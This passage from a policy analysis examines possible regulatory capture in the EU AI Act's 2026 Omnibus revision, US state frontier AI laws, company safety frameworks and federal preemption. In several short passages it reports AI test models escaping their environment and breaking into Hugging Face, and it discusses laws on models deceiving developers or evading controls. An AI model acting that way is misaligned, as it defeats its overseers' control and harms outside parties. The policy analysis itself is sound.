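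AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* counts more cases but has a similar limitation. It identified 249 cases that fitted patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final EU AI Act negotiations and three global AI summits. Press attention was high then, but most revisions happen when it is low. A case that fits a pattern may also have an innocent explanation.

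The interviews by Wei and colleagues suggest that critics will find the first part of Carpenter and Moss's standard especially hard to apply to AI. The experts named 14 goals when asked what regulation should achieve. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. If a revision cuts safety testing and speeds up innovation, people who rank those goals differently will disagree about whether it departed from the public interest, even if they agree about who asked for it. Legislators could narrow that disagreement by stating a law's purpose when they pass it, along with the evidence that would justify weakening it.

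## The 2026 revision of the EU AI Act

The European Union amended its AI Act less than two years after it entered into force, before companies had to follow most of its rules on high-risk systems. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave companies at least another year to comply, mainly because the technical standards meant to help them were late. It also changed some of the rules permanently.

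The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" systems. Some high-risk systems are stand-alone tools for sensitive decisions, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. Others are parts of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts. A separate chapter deals with general-purpose models, including the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini.

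### How the EU can change the Act

The Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an amendment to any part of the Act, but the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both agree. The rules can also be changed in other ways that don't require a vote on a new law.

| Route | Who decides | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Amending regulation | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Anything in the Act |
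| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months | The list of high-risk uses, the computing threshold for general-purpose models and some other details |
| Technical standard | Two European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | What a company can do to be presumed compliant |
| Code of practice | Experts and companies, with the Commission's AI Office | How developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply |
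| Scheduled evaluation | The Commission | Nothing directly, but it can lead to a proposal |

*Article 7* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows the Commission to remove a use from the high-risk list only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it does not reduce the overall level of protection. The second condition is an anti-backsliding clause, which forbids later rules from being weaker than current ones.

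No such clause protects the computing threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model falls under the stricter "systemic risk" rules if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The Commission can change that number when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". Suppose that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's amount each year (an invented rate). After two years, a developer could match a 10²⁵ model with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold would have to fall to keep covering models of that ability. But cheaper chips would also bring more ordinary models above the threshold, and their developers could cite the state of the art to ask for a higher one. The Commission can apply the stricter rules to individual dangerous models below the threshold, which limits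 the harm from setting it too high.

### Who asked for a delay

The pressure for simpler rules began outside the AI industry. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release republished by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), traces the Omnibus to two 2024 reports on the European economy by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. In November 2024, European leaders called for a "simplification revolution". The Commission has since proposed ten packages of amendments, on subjects from farming to chemicals.

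Technology companies then asked for a pause in the AI Act itself. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, did so in June 2025. In July, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no pause. Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause, and in September Draghi proposed pausing the next stage of the high-risk rules.

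Civil society groups opposed reopening the Act. In November 2025, 127 organisations called the wider digital package, which also covered data protection, the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. They objected that the Commission was presenting a loss of protections as a technical tidying-up. Their statement predates the final text, which differed from the Commission's plan in several ways.

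The European Commission justified its proposal by citing consultations throughout 2025 that had revealed problems in carrying out the Act. Companies' requests and real problems may both have influenced the proposal, but the public letters do not show how much each did.

### How the Omnibus passed

The Commission submitted its proposal on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Parliament and the Council reached a deal early on 7 May 2026. They had expected one in late April but disagreed about which products should stay under the Act, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

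The European Parliament approved the revision on 16 June, according to its official record, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council of the EU approved it on 29 June, according to its *Voting result* (2026). Parliament's research service gives 29 May for both votes, but that must be a mistake, because Parliament's committees approved the deal only on 2 June, as the Brussels news service Agence Europe reported in *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply.

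That deadline made the package hard to reject. If legislators had failed to agree in time, companies would have had to follow the high-risk rules without the standards. Anyone who accepted the delay but opposed another amendment had little time to separate the two.

The package also contained a popular new ban on "nudifier" apps, which produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators added it after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Parliament passed the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). As with the 2018 American banking bill, the total does not show how much support the relief for companies had on its own.

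### What the new law changed

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Rules apply from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027, 16 months later |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Rules apply from 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028, 12 months later |
| AI in machinery | The Act's high-risk rules apply directly | Machinery law applies, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to it |
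| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must do their best to ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it, with no guaranteed level |
| Marking AI-generated content | Generators must comply from 2 August 2026 | Those already on the market got until 2 December 2026 |
| Nudifier apps and AI-made child abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |

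The postponement permanently widens an exemption from the high-risk rules. The original Act exempted high-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026 unless their design later changed significantly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moves that cut-off to the day the high-risk rules begin to apply. For AI in regulated products, this moves the cut-off by two years, even though the rules are delayed by only one.

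Under the new dates, a company that launches a tool for ranking job applicants in October 2027 can keep selling it indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements, provided the design stays the same. Under the original dates, the tool would have had to meet them from its first day. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless. Many software companies will lose the exemption because they redesign their products often, but the rule gives them a reason to describe a redesign as minor. Legislators could have postponed the duties without extending the exemption by leaving its cut-off at August 2026. A company launching a tool after that date would still have had until December 2027 to comply.

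A less visible change in the Omnibus reduces what companies must disclose when they exempt themselves from most of the high-risk requirements. A provider can do this if it concludes that its tool poses no significant risk, even though the tool falls in a high-risk area. The provider must still register the tool in a public database, but it no longer has to publish a short summary of its reasons for the exemption. Regulators can ask for the full assessment, while researchers and job applicants will see only which legal ground the provider chose. The EU justified the change as a way to cut paperwork, but it saves little work, because the summary was only a few sentences long and the provider must still write the assessment.

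Some relief depends on company size. Small and medium-sized firms already had simplified documentation and lower maximum fines, and the Omnibus extended both to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited revenue. The Commission estimates that 8,250 more companies benefit. As with banks, size is an imperfect guide to harm. A company with 300 employees can sell hiring software to thousands of employers.

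By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also adopt delegated acts that limit the Act's requirements for products already covered by safety laws that protect people equally well. These delegated acts must not reduce the overall level of protection. Checking whether they do will require technical comparisons between laws on toys, lifts, medical devices and AI, which few people outside those industries are likely to follow.

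Other amendments made the Act stricter. The nudifier ban covers both apps designed for the purpose and general image generators that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The AI Office gained clearer powers to inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties on providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model.

Parliament and the Council also restored some of what the Commission had wanted to remove. The Commission had proposed shifting the duty to promote knowledge of AI from companies to governments, and giving existing generators of AI content six months to add markings instead of four. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies against treating the law as a broad pause in regulation.

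### How missing standards became a reason for delay

The Act states many requirements in general terms. For example, a high-risk system must be "appropriately" accurate and robust, and engineers need to know how to measure that. The EU leaves much of this detail to technical standards written by two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC. A company does not have to follow a standard, but if it does, regulators presume it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The people who write the standards therefore help decide how strict the law is in practice.

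The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records the delays to the standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on how companies should manage quality, appeared in October 2026, after the law had been postponed, and the others were still unfinished.

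The first deadline was probably unrealistic. The EU did not publish the final Act until July 2024, so the committees had only nine months to work from a settled text. The technology was also changing quickly, and standards need broad agreement among people from many countries.

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that writes the AI standards. It found that 55 percent of the 143 members worked for companies or consultancies, and 9 percent represented civil society. National standards bodies cast the final votes, so these shares do not measure influence, and companies employ many of the engineers who understand the subject. Still, many of the people writing the standards worked for firms that would gain from a delay.

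That is a conflict of interest, but no evidence here shows that anyone worked slowly on purpose, and CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up the work. Weak standards are a more likely danger than deliberate delay. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that industry's part in setting standards could weaken the constraints on AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Most of the standards are unfinished, so nobody can test that prediction yet.

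The EU postponed companies' obligations partly because public bodies had not met their own. In the preamble to the Omnibus, it also cites late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities to enforce the Act. The Act let the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies failed to deliver, but these specifications were not ready either.

The Commission proposed to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the standards. The rules would have applied after a transition period once the Commission confirmed that enough support was available, with a maximum delay of 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 for products. This would have rewarded slow work on the committees, because each month without standards would have delayed the rules by another month, up to the maximum. Parliament and the Council removed that incentive by choosing fixed dates. But they set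 both dates at the Commission's maximum delay, so companies no longer faced the possibility of an earlier start.

### General-purpose models and their code of practice

The companies' letter of July 2025 had also asked for a delay for general-purpose models, but they did not get one. Developers of new models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, including assessing and reducing severe risks from the most capable models. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

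This counts against the idea that the largest AI developers dictated the revision, because these are the rules that apply to them most directly. Missing standards could have served as an excuse here too, because the Commission had not even requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026.

The Act relies on a code of practice to explain in detail how developers can meet its general duties. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, academics and civil society. Most leading Western developers signed it in 2025, though Meta refused. A weaker code could make the Act's duties easier to satisfy, and changing the code requires no vote in Parliament or the Council. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that model developers had been given special workshops with the experts during drafting. The experts needed to know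 what developers could do, but other participants had less chance to respond to what the developers said.

The Omnibus ended the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal act that made it valid throughout the EU. The Commission now only publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The EU argued that a formal act was unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect. That is true of the present code, but the change removed one way to give a future code more authority.

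### Capture, repair or wasted time

The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Omnibus did too little for companies. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. If the requirements are excessive, postponing them saves companies money for a while, but they will still have to meet the same requirements later.

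Raposo's criticism is also evidence against the strongest claims of capture, since most of the high-risk requirements survived. But companies may have another chance to get them changed before the new deadlines, because the Commission opened a wider review of its digital laws on the day it proposed the Omnibus.

The warning signs from "Telling capture from correction" give a mixed result.

| Warning sign | Digital Omnibus on AI |
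|---|---|
| Threshold moved without new risk data | Partly: relief now reaches small mid-caps, but the computing threshold did not move |
| Costs re-estimated but not benefits | Largely: the Commission estimated savings for companies, without a full impact assessment |
| Change made without notice | No: legislators debated and voted in public, though under time pressure |
| Growing number of waivers | Partly: more systems will qualify for the exemption for existing products |
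| Repeated postponement | Partly: the standards bodies missed two deadlines, and the law has been delayed once |
| Text matching one firm's request | Weak: many companies asked for a delay, and they wanted a longer and wider one |
| Lopsided contact | Yes on the standards committee, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count |
| Staff moving between government and firms | Unknown |

The postponement itself seems mostly to fix a practical problem. Companies wanted it, but they would have struggled to comply efficiently without standards, guidance or functioning authorities. Elected governments also had their own reasons for wanting lighter regulation. Sixteen months may be longer than necessary, but nobody can say how much longer until the standards are finished.

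Late standards do not explain why the cut-off for existing systems had to move, or why companies no longer have to publish their reasons for exempting themselves. These two changes fit a claim of corrosive capture better than the delay does. To establish capture, an investigator would have to find out who asked for the changes and whether officials had planned something else.

The next scheduled reviews will come when the postponed rules are still new. According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, the Commission must report by 2 August 2028 on whether to add new areas to the high-risk list. This is a better question than the one American banking regulators ask in their ten-year review, because it covers gaps as well as burdens. But the rules for AI in products take effect that day, and those for stand-alone systems will have applied for only eight months. Regulators will have had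 little time to find out whether the rules prevent harm, although companies will already know what they have spent on preparing.

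## American frontier AI laws and company safety frameworks

The United States has no federal law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so California, New York and Illinois have passed their own. Each state requires the largest developers to follow a safety framework, a document in which a developer states how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Each also lets the developer rewrite its framework, so a company can change part of what the law requires of it without persuading a legislator or an agency official.

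### Who can change the state laws

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Their safety frameworks must address "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon such as a bioweapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping control.

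New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same thresholds and nearly the same definitions. They differ more in who can revise the rules. This comparison relies on the version of the RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate and on the description of SB 315 in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
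|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who can change the thresholds | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature |
| Who recommends changes each year | Department of Technology, from 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, from 2028 | Emergency management agency, from 2029 |
| What officials can change alone | Which federal rules can replace the state's incident reports | Any rules needed to carry out the Act, including extra reporting duties | Filing forms, and which federal rules can replace the state's |
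| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Under SB 53, a California department reviews each year whether the law's definitions still describe the frontier of AI development. The review can lead to a wider law as easily as a narrower one, but SB 53 has no anti-backsliding clause. The department must hear from academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies, though the statute does not name consumer or safety groups.

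The computing threshold will need review soon, because some of the most capable models already fall below 10²⁶ operations. The revenue threshold is fixed at $500 million, so inflation and growth will bring more companies above it over time. Those companies will have the same reason the regional banks had to ask for a higher threshold.

All three states let a developer satisfy some duties by following a federal rule if that rule is at least roughly as strict. California and New York must withdraw that permission if the federal rule no longer qualifies, which protects their incident reporting if the federal rule is quietly weakened. This does not protect the laws from Congress, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

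### How New York rewrote its law at signature

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Industry groups had lobbied legislators against it, and by November they were pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators later pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Hochul's draft amendments replaced the whole bill with text taken almost word for word from SB 53, according to City & State (2025).

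Hochul signed the original *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) in December 2025, after its sponsors had agreed to replace it, and she signed the replacement on 27 March 2026. The change counts as a revision because the original had become law, although Hochul and the sponsors agreed on it while negotiating over her signature.

| Subject | As first passed | As rewritten |
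|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No such ban |
| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Include stolen models and failed controls, if they are evidence of increased risk | Mostly those that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic damage |
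| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders to stop a violation | The attorney general can seek them | Not mentioned |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | No separate rule |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

Under the original, a developer would have had to report the theft of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. The replacement requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. The San Francisco Public Press described this as turning an early warning system into a record of disasters. That is mostly right, but a developer must still report one kind of incident even if no one is hurt. This is when a model deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls,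 outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and materially increases catastrophic risk by doing so.

The revenue threshold could exempt a well-funded start-up. The original would have covered a company that spent $300 million on training but earned only $50 million a year, while the replacement would not impose the main duties on it. The fines also became small relative to developers' revenue. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from 2 percent of that revenue to 0.2 percent.

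A few changes made the law stricter. The sponsors won a dedicated office that can write rules, and developers must now send it regular summaries of any risks they have assessed from their internal use of their own models. The harm threshold fell from at least 100 dead or seriously injured people to more than 50. According to Dayen in *The American Prospect*, the negotiations also improved on Hochul's first draft, which allowed 15 days for incident reports and capped every fine at $1 million.

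Hochul objected that the original would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the rewrite as a way to reduce the patchwork of state laws. These arguments are reasonable for the ban on "unreasonable" risk, because a developer could not know in advance where a court would draw the line. They do not explain the lower fines, because a $10 million maximum is as specific as a $1 million one, and a company can comply with two states' laws even if one state's fines are higher.

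The industry's effort to change the law is well documented. The San Francisco Public Press describes a campaign by Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the law's two sponsors, said he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. Opponents of the bill held fundraisers for Hochul, but so did the other sponsor, Alex Bores, whose event raised about $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations influenced her decisions.

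People who had seen Hochul's draft told Lapowsky, writing for the newsletter *Transformer*, that it went further than Tech:NYC had sought. If so, she was not simply passing on one group's requests. The case for corrosive capture is still stronger here than for the EU's postponement, because the rewrite removed protections permanently and followed an organised campaign. But it remains unproven that the campaign caused the change, rather than Hochul's own wish to match California.

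One of Lapowsky's sources feared that California's law, SB 53, which was meant as a minimum, would become the most that any state required. Illinois has since gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires annual independent audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required such audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but California dropped the requirement before the bill passed.

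### Colorado's postponement and replacement

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies that develop or use AI for decisions such as hiring, lending and housing to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It did not address catastrophic risk. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

They could not agree on how to do so. In a special session in August 2025, they moved the start to 30 June 2026 without changing the duties. In May 2026 they replaced the Act with a narrower law that begins in January 2027. The new law dropped the duty of care and the required impact assessments. It relies mainly on telling people when an automated system plays a part in an important decision and giving them ways to challenge the result.

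Companies that waited saved the cost of assessments that the state no longer requires. However, Polis had asked for revisions from the beginning, and legislators debated them openly for two years, so the delay did not hide the change from the public.

### A rule that the company writes

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, when it applies safeguards and how it protects model weights. The developer must follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it does not. The Act does not set a maximum level of risk.

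This approach grew out of voluntary promises. Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the bill as a way to write developers' existing commitments into law and hold all developers accountable. Developers know their models best, and a statute with detailed technical limits would soon be outdated. A legal duty to keep published promises also improves on voluntary promises, which a company could break without penalty.

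The law requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can make the change without getting approval or inviting comments first. The law does not define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) points out. New York and Illinois have the same 30-day rule.

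Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release any model that fails a certain security test. It drops the promise on 1 March, releases a model that fails the test on 8 March, and publishes the new framework with its reasons on 30 March. The text of SB 53 appears to allow this. The developer would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it released the model, so an attentive reader might notice the failed test, but the public might not learn of the new policy until about three weeks after the release.

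In the solvent example, the equivalent law would let warehouse operators choose how often to test their gas detectors and fine operators only for missing their own schedules. An operator could move from testing every 30 days to every 90 just by explaining why, which is more freedom than even Boeing has under delegated certification.

Fining companies for breaking their own promises may also discourage them from making strict ones, since each added safeguard is another promise they can be fined for breaking. Illinois's audits do not remove this problem, because they check whether companies comply with "their own standards", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it. An auditor can therefore catch a developer that ignores its framework, but not one that has weakened it.

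The original RAISE Act offered better protection against developers weakening their safety protocols. It also let developers revise their protocols, and did not even require them to justify a change, but it separately banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. That ban would have applied regardless of what was in the protocol. When New York removed the ban, the developer's own protocol became the main limit on what the developer could release.

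### How Anthropic and OpenAI changed their frameworks

Anthropic's first framework, published in 2023, committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promises regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals. It would still consider a delay if it believed it was ahead of its competitors and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

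Kaplan's argument has some merit, because if one careful company paused, less careful ones could take the lead. But the company could easily have foreseen competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Chris Painter of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, told Time that he understood the change but worried that danger could now grow gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. Outsiders can check whether a company has kept to a fixed limit, but it is much harder for them to tell whether it has broken a promise that depends on its own view of its lead and of the risk.

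OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to loosen its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it announced the change and kept its own protections stronger than the rival's. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that these safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It promised to clarify the wording, which it called ambiguous. A company that writes a rule and also interprets it has an advantage in such disputes, even when its interpretation is honest.

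OpenAI's larger rewrite later that year instead made its safety rules stricter. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules because of the breach. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

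Anthropic relaxed a promise because of competition, and OpenAI tightened its rules after an embarrassing breach. SB 53 requires only that a company publish either kind of change and give a reason for it. The law also doesn't prevent OpenAI from reversing its changes once people have forgotten the breach.

### Moving the decision to Congress

Companies that dislike a state's law can also ask Congress to override it. This is called preemption, and it revises every state's rules at once and can stop states from strengthening them later. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, supporters failed to get a similar ban into the annual defence bill. President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal those laws, which only Congress or the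 courts could displace.

By 2026 the main proposals combined federal safety rules with preemption of state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with bipartisan support. It would require independent evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk, and would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Senators from both parties were negotiating a separate bill but disagreed over how far it should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026).

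On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main terms. The Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. No other agency could suspend a model. Evaluators would register with the department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would preempt state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

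*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to weigh the harm that blocking it would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin also thought the bill would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a frontier model.

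That last criticism needs some qualification, because none of the three state laws lets officials block a model for being too dangerous. New York removed its ban before it could be used, so the draft would add a federal power that the states' frontier laws lack. But the states would lose their chance to create such a power, and their courts might lose other ways to stop a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Hashim also thinks the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment are good.

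The most serious weakness is that only Congress could later strengthen the system, because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Fixing the rules in place could also keep the department from quietly relaxing them, but it makes sense only if the rules are strong at the start, and Anthropic itself expects AI to change very quickly. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that a law preempting many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

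Within days, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints. Anthropic was responding to public criticism of a document it had not meant to publish, which fits Culpepper's view that business has less freedom once people are watching.

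The similarity of the states' frontier laws weakens the usual argument for preemption, which is that companies cannot follow fifty different laws. Crowell & Moring concludes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that the three states have already, in effect, created a national compliance standard. Congress had passed neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft by early December 2026.

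### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin describes it as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. This is a counterexample to the pattern of firms using later revision to weaken rules, because OpenAI asked for more duties than the original law imposed.

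The breach at Hugging Face exposed a gap in SB 53, which did not require OpenAI to report it. OpenAI disclosed the breach anyway. The models had not killed or injured anyone or caused $1 billion in damage, so the breach fell outside most of the Act's definition of a critical safety incident. Extending the law to models in training would therefore not close the gap unless legislators also widened that definition. OpenAI proposed adding conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" would allow a report before serious harm occurred.

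New York's original law might have covered the breach as written. It required developers to report incidents that were evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request and the critical failure of technical controls. It was due to take effect in March 2026, four months before the breach. Whether it would have applied depends on how far OpenAI had developed or operated the models in New York. Still, New York had removed a broader version of the protection that OpenAI later asked California to add.

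Several facts support taking the request at face value. OpenAI had learned from its own failure that the law did not cover an important kind of incident, and it had information that legislators lacked. It had also endorsed Illinois's law, which requires annual audits. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI.

Self-interest could explain the request just as well. OpenAI was already tightening its own rules, so a legal duty to monitor models in training would cost it little and would make its rivals pay for monitoring too. If monitoring cost every developer $30 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 6 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million but only 0.1 percent for one earning $30 billion. Asking for a new rule also helps repair a damaged reputation, and a company that drafts the definition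 can keep it narrow. OpenAI's wording would not obviously cover a model that disabled its developer's own monitoring without interfering with anyone else's systems.

Brockman's donations to the fund that campaigned against the RAISE Act justify some scepticism, although he gave as an individual and his donations do not establish what the company wants. Most likely, both motives played a part. Even so, the request would not be corrosive capture, because it would make the law stricter. It could be entry-barrier capture if the new duties burdened smaller rivals without making models safer, but monitoring for break-ins would address a danger that has already occurred.

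Legislators can judge the proposal without deciding how sincere OpenAI is. They could accept the extension to models in training and define an incident more broadly than OpenAI suggested, for instance by restoring the requirement to report stolen weights. New York's new office may be able to add some of these reports by regulation, because its rulemaking power covers additional reporting duties. OpenAI's reaction to a broader version would be better evidence of its motives than the request itself. The company made the request ten days before California's 2026 legislative session ended, while the breach was still in the news, and it would have to keep arguing for the change after the attention had passed.

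## Measures against captured revision

Each countermeasure works on only one stage of a revision. A public log of lobbyists' meetings might have mattered for the air-toxics exemptions, which plants requested by email, but it would not have stopped Congress from raising the bank threshold in 2018, because Congress debated that change openly. Moss and Carpenter describe research on preventing capture as at an early stage, so most of the evidence comes from single cases. They also think American agencies already resist capture better than many people assume, and that reformers should avoid damaging existing protections.

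### Public logs of contacts and waivers

The cheapest measure is a public list of who contacted officials about a rule, and when. Much of what researchers know about lobbying over rules comes from the logs kept by the White House regulatory office and the Dodd-Frank regulators. The logs did not obviously discourage lobbying, since banks still attended hundreds of meetings.

A log affects a decision only if someone reads it and objects. Moss and Carpenter cite research on the Progressive Era, a period of reform in the early twentieth century, that found lawmakers were more likely to break from their usual voting patterns after journalists exposed a problem. Agency officials are not elected, so publicity probably influences them less.

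An AI law could require the agency to publish any draft wording it receives from outsiders, with the sender's name, before it decides on an amendment. Anyone could then compare that wording with the final text. A log of meetings would be less useful, because lobbyists can avoid it by telephoning and readers learn little from an entry such as "discussed testing requirements".

A register of waivers would list the developer, the requirement waived, the reason, the expiry date and whether the developer was using an equally safe substitute. Without that last detail, nobody could tell how much protection the nearly 1,700 offshore drilling waivers had removed. Some AI entries would have to be published later, because describing a security weakness could help an attacker. Officials may also have fewer useful conversations if they have to document each one.

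### Notice for every substantive change

A stricter notice rule would make agencies publish the wording of every substantive change before it takes effect, even if they consider it minor. The Department of Health and Human Services did something similar from 1971 to 2025, when it invited comments on rules that the law exempted from public comment. This suggests that the requirement is workable, but the department's leaders were free to end the practice and did, so the duty needs to be in a statute.

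The main drawback of adding procedure is delay. In *Old and New Capture*, Shapiro describes a "new capture" in which officials want to serve the public but cannot, because procedures have piled up while budgets have shrunk. Agencies typically take four to eight years or longer to issue a significant new rule. More procedure would slow stronger rules as well as weaker ones, which benefits any firm that prefers the current rule.

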